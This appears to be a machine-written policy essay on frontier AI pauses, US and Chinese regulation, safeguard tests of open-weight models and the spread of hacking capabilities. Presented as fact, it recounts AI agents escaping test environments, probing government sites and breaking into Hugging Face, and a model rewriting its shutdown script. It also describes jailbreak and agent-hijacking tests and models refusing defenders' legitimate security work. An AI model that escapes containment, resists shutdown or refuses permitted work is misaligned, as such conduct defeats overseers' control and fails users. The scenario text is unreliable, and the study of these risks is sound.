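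Outsiders find it difficult to establish what happened even after a pause becomes public. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided on the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The company's November account, summarised in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), has the pause beginning several days earlier and gives a different cause. The dates and the configuration error in the table come from the November account. OpenAI also said in November that it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

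Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something went wrong. They are good evidence that the company will stop after an incident, but not much evidence of whether it tests long enough to prevent one.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model is more interesting because Amodei says no incident prompted it. During pretraining, a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to projects such as alignment. The delay will continue if the company has not made enough progress by January. KIberblick's *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recently held back new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

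This also calls for caution, because the delay covers only pretraining and other research and development continues, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. One reader of StanislavKrym's forum post about the news, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, but it seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because moving 100 scarce specialists to other work is disruptive and wouldn't be part of a normal training cycle.

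Amodei hopes that if Anthropic succeeds while behaving responsibly, its rivals will copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's success also encourages rivals to race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. Developers face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require published frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Both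 laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws have already affected what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate governance framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Presumably it could relax those practices without breaking the law.

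California's law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, but it doesn't set a minimum testing period. A company that wants shorter tests can write a weaker policy. The fines are also small for companies of this size. At its mid-2026 rate, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes. Lawsuits might have more effect. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

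The Illinois audits could do more for testing than the other requirements, because outsiders would no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill for access. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The federal law that Amodei wants would set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas.

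### Which rivalry is to blame?

People close to the problem mostly describe a race between companies. The City AM article names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals, all American. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives and describes a contest for market share and investors' money, but points out that Anthropic is winning it.

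Amodei's own estimates support this explanation. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese one. But if Graylin is right that the gap with China is only two or three months, Chinese companies put almost as much pressure on American companies as American companies put on each other.

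Rivalry between states seems to matter more for whether governments will regulate. Amodei's proposal to bind all American developers by law needs Washington's support, but the Trump administration has largely resisted binding regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Later that month, Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead.

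Bessent's argument is strongest if China is close behind, but a lead as large as the one Trump described would leave plenty of time for longer tests. Together, their statements suggest that officials may oppose a slowdown whatever the size of the lead. Competition with China can therefore prolong a race to the bottom between American companies even if it didn't start it.

The gap with China may also affect companies directly. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic felt able to slow down because Chinese laboratories were falling behind, now that American companies had made their models harder to copy. This is only a guess, but it fits the argument that a longer national lead leaves more room for caution.

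### Would an adoption-first policy help?

An adoption-first policy slows frontier development only if it takes resources away from that work. If a government moved chips and money from training new models to running existing ones, testers would probably have more time with each new model. The shift could also reduce the danger during training.

An adoption-first strategy would do much less about the pressure to release models quickly, because companies competing to spread their products have a strong reason to release them first. If two companies are bidding to supply a country's hospitals, the one that spends an extra month on testing may lose a contract that lasts for years. Altman's promise that new models would still arrive soon suggests that companies try hard to protect their next release, even when they are willing to delay longer-term research. Anthropic's decision to hold back models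 until its filters improved is evidence to the contrary.

The index grades don't suggest that a national emphasis on adoption makes companies more careful. DeepSeek, whose government has set ambitious targets for spreading AI, received an F, but so did xAI, and American companies' grades ranged from C+ to F, so national strategy explains little of the variation. This evidence is inconclusive because the index covers so few companies and three of the lowest grades went to firms that didn't answer the survey.

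Wide adoption could reward careful testing if customers could see it. Amodei says rivals become much more interested in a safety practice when a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This incentive is probably strongest for problems that customers would notice, as with other safety work that improves a product.

A government could relieve some of the competitive pressure to shorten safety testing by making independent testing a condition of selling AI to public bodies, since every supplier would then face the same delay. The condition would also have to cover training and internal use to address dangers that arise before release. This would be an adoption-first policy, but most of the benefit would come from holding all suppliers to the same rule, which a frontier-first government could also do.

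## How well safeguarded are the models promoted for worldwide use?

A hospital that buys a hosted AI service can demand proof of testing before it signs the contract, but someone who downloads an open-weight model has no contract or seller through which to demand it. Many of the Chinese models now spreading around the world are open-weight. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that found seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

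American government testers found that the leading Chinese open-weight model of mid-2026 answered far more sensitive biology questions than American hosted models, and never refused to help build hacking tools. Open weights probably explain much of this difference, although the tests could not separate the effect of open weights from that of Chinese developers' practices.

### What a download leaves out

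A provider's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so people who download a model don't get them. 刘 reports that DeepSeek acknowledges this about its filters in its release policy. In a test by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

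A model's trained refusals come with its weights, but users can weaken or remove them, sometimes by accident. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it with their own data, and that standard tests often miss the change. A power company that adapted a model to its maintenance manuals could make it less safe without knowing.

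Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, because other people keep copies and can pass them on. Licences give developers only weak control over how people use the model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

The price of hardware gives some protection for now. Running the most capable open-weight models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of equipment, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), so many users reach these models through companies that host them. A host could add its own filters, though users who disliked them could move to another host. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba have begun seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue, and the contracts for these payments could also require filters.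 Hosts' filters would not stop attackers who can afford to buy or rent the hardware themselves.

### The American tests of GLM-5.2

The most detailed comparison is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, as someone hosting it privately might. It tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 the same way. For the safeguard tests, the American models (Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) had the same filters that the public gets.

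Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Others used agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it follows them.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw | Never refused |
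| Sensitive biology questions | Answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones |
| Hijacking with the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to each model by an automated system | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones |

GLM-5.2 refused when a request stated a malicious purpose and helped when it didn't, so an attacker could often get help by not mentioning the purpose. But a model that refused all work on attacks would hinder some defenders, who also build attacks, for example to prove that a flaw is real. Hall reports that when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

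The biology result is more worrying because GLM-5.2 also gave more detailed answers than the American models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2's refusals were weaker, but not that it could help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking. This matters for wide adoption, because a company that lets an agent read its email needs to know that a stranger can't take over the agent. It doesn't help when the attacker is the person running the model. GLM-5.2 also did fairly well against jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. CAISI warns, however, that it tried to defeat the safeguards only through prompts. It didn't test any version of a model with the trained refusals removed, so an attacker with the weights could do more than these results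 suggest.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to use American AI, which is a reason to read its reports on Chinese models carefully. The favourable findings about GLM-5.2 make this report more credible. A bigger problem is that the American models had filters and the Chinese models did not. This is a reasonable way to compare what a user can get from each model, but it is weak evidence of which companies trained their models more carefully. CAISI also didn't test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek host themselves, which might have done better.

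### Kimi K3 and the missing filters

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, jointly examined its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations.

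Kimi K3 was better at this work than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome in this test is an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

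The testers also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model did something that would normally set off an alarm, so one success in ten is weak evidence about how it would perform against well-defended companies. The result is more relevant to small organisations with poor security.

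These were preliminary results from a small number of tests, and the testers estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the Chrome flaws alone. They also ran the American closed models with their filters turned off to measure the most each model could do, as CAISI did when it measured capability for its GLM-5.2 report. The scores therefore show what an American developer, or a customer with special access, could do with these models. An ordinary customer might get much less help. For an attacker without special access, a Chinese open-weight model may be closer in practical usefulness to an American hosted one than the scores suggest, and on some tasks it may be more useful.

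The two agencies published their assessment on 23 July. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot posted the weights four days later. Here the testing was early enough to inform the decision on whether to release the weights, but the testers had no power over that decision.

### Chinese models or open models?

American and French open-weight models have the same basic weakness as GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads one runs it without the provider's filters. Özcan and colleagues found that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. They also found that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had a framework for filtering users' requests but no further testing of what its models could do.

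Some Chinese companies don't release their best models. ByteDance, for example, keeps its Doubao models closed. Webster describes China's rules for AI services hosted within the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. A filter for political speech doesn't stop anyone from making a pathogen, but a company that already screens every request could also screen for dangerous biology.

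Among the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested under the same conditions, GLM-5.2 answered the fewest sensitive biology questions. Developers' training choices evidently make some difference even when the weights are open, at least until someone removes the refusals.

Two more tests would help separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. CAISI lists no American open-weight model in its safeguard tests, so it could test one without filters alongside GLM-5.2. It could also repeat the tests on the American closed models with their filters turned off, since it already has access to such versions. If the closed models then answered nearly as many biology questions as GLM-5.2, most of the American advantage would come from filters and would disappear if American companies released their weights.

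According to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington had shifted by July 2026 toward banning open-weight models by country of origin. A ban might keep Chinese models out of American businesses, but it would hardly affect criminals abroad and would not cover American open-weight models. The 2025 American action plan encourages developers to release such models, so promoting them worldwide could create the same problem that American officials find in Chinese models.

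### DeepSeek's new release policy

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, is much more specific about when the company will and won't release weights.

DeepSeek will assess each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means deceiving or persuading people on a large scale, or influencing important decision-makers. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that, for each area, evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

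Each model gets a separate grade in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face the strictest review if it is unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
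| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin and records it internally |

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that for L2 models DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after release, and will consider releasing the weights in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's own website doesn't count as approval to release it for download.

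In 赵's account, DeepSeek turns off the protections in its hosted service and tests the model again. This is probably the best part of the policy, because it brings the evaluation closer to what an outsider will have. An attacker could also remove the model's trained refusals, so DeepSeek would need to test the model with those removed too to find out how much help a determined attacker could get.

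Because the tiers move with competitors' models, a dangerous model can fall into L1 once a rival has released the weights of a stronger one. Ten slightly weaker models could still add to the danger by being cheaper to run or easier to modify, although attackers might prefer the rival's model. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which would help if the company acted on the results.

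The ethics committee is less independent than its name might suggest. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts if needed. Some of the members will have spent months preparing the model they are asked to hold back. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder to hide a bad result, but the committee can still overrule the evaluators' findings.

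Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's release decisions. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. Each model will come with a statement that names the risks DeepSeek assessed and gives its reasons for release, but the statement might not show how close the model came to a red line.

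The policy's current status is also uncertain. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), gave no reason. DeepSeek may be correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy.

Even if DeepSeek follows its policy strictly, it is only one developer. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems. 观察者网 reports that two other developers, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer. Removing an ability could work better than adding a refusal, because there would be less for an attacker to unlock, but it would also make the models less useful to people like Hugging Face's investigators.

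### From open release to tiered control in Beijing

The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed both releases. Officials have strong reasons to favour openness. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and that Chinese chipmakers can design their products to suit it. Openness also helps companies win foreign users. A director at Z.ai told ChinaTalk that the company has to release its weights to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service.

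If foreign customers avoid services hosted by Chinese companies, a Chinese company that offers a dangerous model only through its own filtered service will lose many of them, so safeguards conflict directly with adoption.

Support for some limits has nevertheless been growing. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Companies would only have to register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Companies generally could not release core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases, including models whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

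By July an account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to the public, and the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. But Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the idea had not yet become law.

In October, the government proposed legal restrictions on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface without a licence. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said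 that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The exemptions for public technology and hosted access make sense for safety, because nobody can recall GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and the provider of a hosted model keeps control of it. Beyond those exemptions, the list's effect depends on how the ministry simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The list could become the first real check on Chinese open-weight releases if officials review test results and sometimes refuse licences, but it will change very little if they only record each model's name.

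### Do any of these rules bind?

DeepSeek's policy currently binds the company only as far as its managers want it to. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The draft export list would have the force of law, and it already has some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect. Registration gives the government useful notice of a company's plans, but it isn't a requirement to get permission.

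American law restricts published weights even less, and Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling them. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The safety laws in California and New York wouldn't cover every important developer. For example, Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, far below the $500 million threshold in both laws.

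The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models comes closer to treating all developers alike. It advises them to build in safeguards before release, whether the weights are open or closed, and acknowledges that they will struggle to monitor misuse afterwards.

Chinese officials will presumably enforce their own rules according to the dangers they see for China. Webster expects them to restrict open releases only when a security risk they can't reduce outweighs the economic and diplomatic benefits. He thinks a major cyberattack using a Chinese model or a laboratory demonstration that AI can help create a dangerous pathogen might change their minds. Because Chinese models are somewhat behind the American frontier, officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to stop a release.

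This is a risky way to manage models that cannot be recalled. It depends on American companies noticing and disclosing a danger before a Chinese developer posts a model with the same ability. It may work for hacking, where failures are often visible within days, but a dangerous biological ability could go unnoticed until someone used it.

The best evidence that the new rules are binding would be a Chinese company or ministry withholding a finished model's weights for safety reasons, despite losing foreign customers. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, but Webster thinks this was most likely for business reasons. Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

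## How quickly dangerous capabilities reach more actors

Withholding a model's weights protects the public only until another developer releases a model with the same capabilities. In hacking, where the measurements are best, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. By early October, an attacker had reportedly used a cheap open-weight model to break into several South Korean banks.

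### Two effects of falling costs

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find algorithms that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

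A model's performance can be written as f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions become more efficient over time. This lowers the cost of any fixed level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that any fixed budget buys (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while smaller developers are still reaching earlier ones.

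Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost of reaching that level about 13-fold every two years. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later and $600,000 two years after that. The nine-month figure comes from image recognition, so these estimates are only a rough guide for language models.

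Open release spreads dangerous capabilities much faster than falling training costs do. A criminal gang might wait many years before it could afford to train a model that once cost $100 million, but it can download one the day the developer posts the weights.

Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models to defend everyone against weaker models that other actors control. This seems most promising in software, where a stronger model can find a flaw before a weaker one does. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

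### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner thinks trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading permanently is a mistake. She compares AI with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A government can still limit who trains the largest models, since those always need huge computing clusters. Limiting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder because its cost keeps falling.

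Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping new frontier models closed. Forecasters can also identify a dangerous capability before it arrives, so that preparations start sooner. Toner doesn't promise that this will work, and she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once.

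The buffer can last longer than the open-weight lag if few people can afford to run the new open model, or end sooner if attackers bypass the safeguards on a hosted model.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

The most careful public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones meant for people with ten years' experience. It also tested them on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later gave Kimi K3. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates. CAISI (2026) used the same method, with its own tests, to estimate how far GLM-5.2 was behind.

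| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all capabilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

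The lag seems to have narrowed, since it was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates are similar. For example, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The lag was longer than seven months in the network attack, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new. But AISI's testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than they found.

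It is harder to estimate how many months Kimi K3 lags behind closed models. UK AISI and CAISI place it above GLM-5.2, and it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. But four publicly available closed models had already completed the attack. The best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3 succeeded once. The agencies had too few results to convert this difference into months reliably.

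A few months is a large difference when capability grows quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to half as long.

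### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company's testers worried most about its ability to build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model could turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and then join them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 public benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of trend.

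Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before a similar model became widely available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for the participants and $4 million in donations for groups that maintain open-source software.

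The buffer lasted less than five months. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). At the end of September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

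Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Z.ai's own description of the model is close to Anthropic's. The comparison covers only exploit building, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at other tasks.

At first, defenders found flaws faster than they could repair them. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks. Repairs also protect only the people who install them.

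Some defenders did much better. The reading list *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* includes an account of how the Firefox browser's developers used the model and dealt with more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Firefox has a professional security team and can update itself on users' computers, two advantages that a small hospital with old software lacks.

Restricted access also left most defenders out. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. A software developer's account in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* supports this argument. He says Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to help secure his team's own product. So the release that ended the buffer also gave many small defenders their first unrestricted tool of this quality. Whether they gain more than attackers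 probably depends on how quickly they can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

The case also shows how hard it is to predict when a buffer will end. Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the training that developers do after a model has learned general abilities. Toner had a similar worry, that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In July, AISI's testers had declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, and one did so within weeks.

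### How racing feeds diffusion

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, lets followers benefit from the leader's spending. Federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 copied both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to the claim.

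It isn't clear how much of the catching up comes from copying, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* credits Z.ai's skill at post-training. Copying also seems to transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would collect few answers to them. If this is right, filters on hosted models slow the spread of a capability as well as limiting its direct misuse.

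But a filter on hacking may not be enough, because general programming skill is most of what a good hacker needs. Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working independently, and Anthropic didn't train it on security tasks. A follower could copy ordinary coding answers, which no filter would block, and then develop the hacking ability through its own post-training. Coding agents are also among the most valuable products a company can sell, so even a country that wants only wide adoption has good reason to build models with the same programming skill.

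A capability becomes widely available after it first appears and a further lag has passed. A race at the frontier makes it appear sooner. If American companies build something dangerous six months sooner and the lag stays at five months, everyone else also gets it six months sooner. A government that promotes open weights shortens the lag. When rival countries pursue the two strategies at the same time, as the United States and China largely do, they make dangerous capabilities widely available sooner than either strategy would alone.

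A longer lead in AI doesn't automatically mean a longer delay before dangerous capabilities spread, because everyone who buys access to a model gets a chance to copy its capabilities. Withholding the model avoids this but makes its weights a more attractive target for thieves, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out about Mythos Preview.

### What it costs to run a dangerous model

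Large models need a lot of memory, which keeps some people from running them at home. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at only four bits each, they would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion parameters, would need about 375 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of most laptops.

This barrier is already weakening. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that it runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. The full model's test results may not apply to the smaller one.

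Attackers can also rent access to models. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker at hacking, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. For criminals who try thousands of targets and need only a few successes, the lower price may matter more than using a model that is a few months behind.

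### The arithmetic of many actors

A formula shows why the number of actors with access matters. Suppose n actors each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, ten actors give a total risk of about 1% a year, 100 give about 10%, and 1,000 give about 63%. To bring the risk from 1,000 actors back down to 1%, better safeguards or defences would have to cut each actor's chance a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

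These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows p and both of the formula's assumptions are false. Actors' chances aren't independent, since they use the same few models and face the same defences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world's defences are good enough to stop everyone, and a 10% chance that they are so poor that each of 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of success. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 10%. The bad case is worse, though, because about ten actors would succeed.

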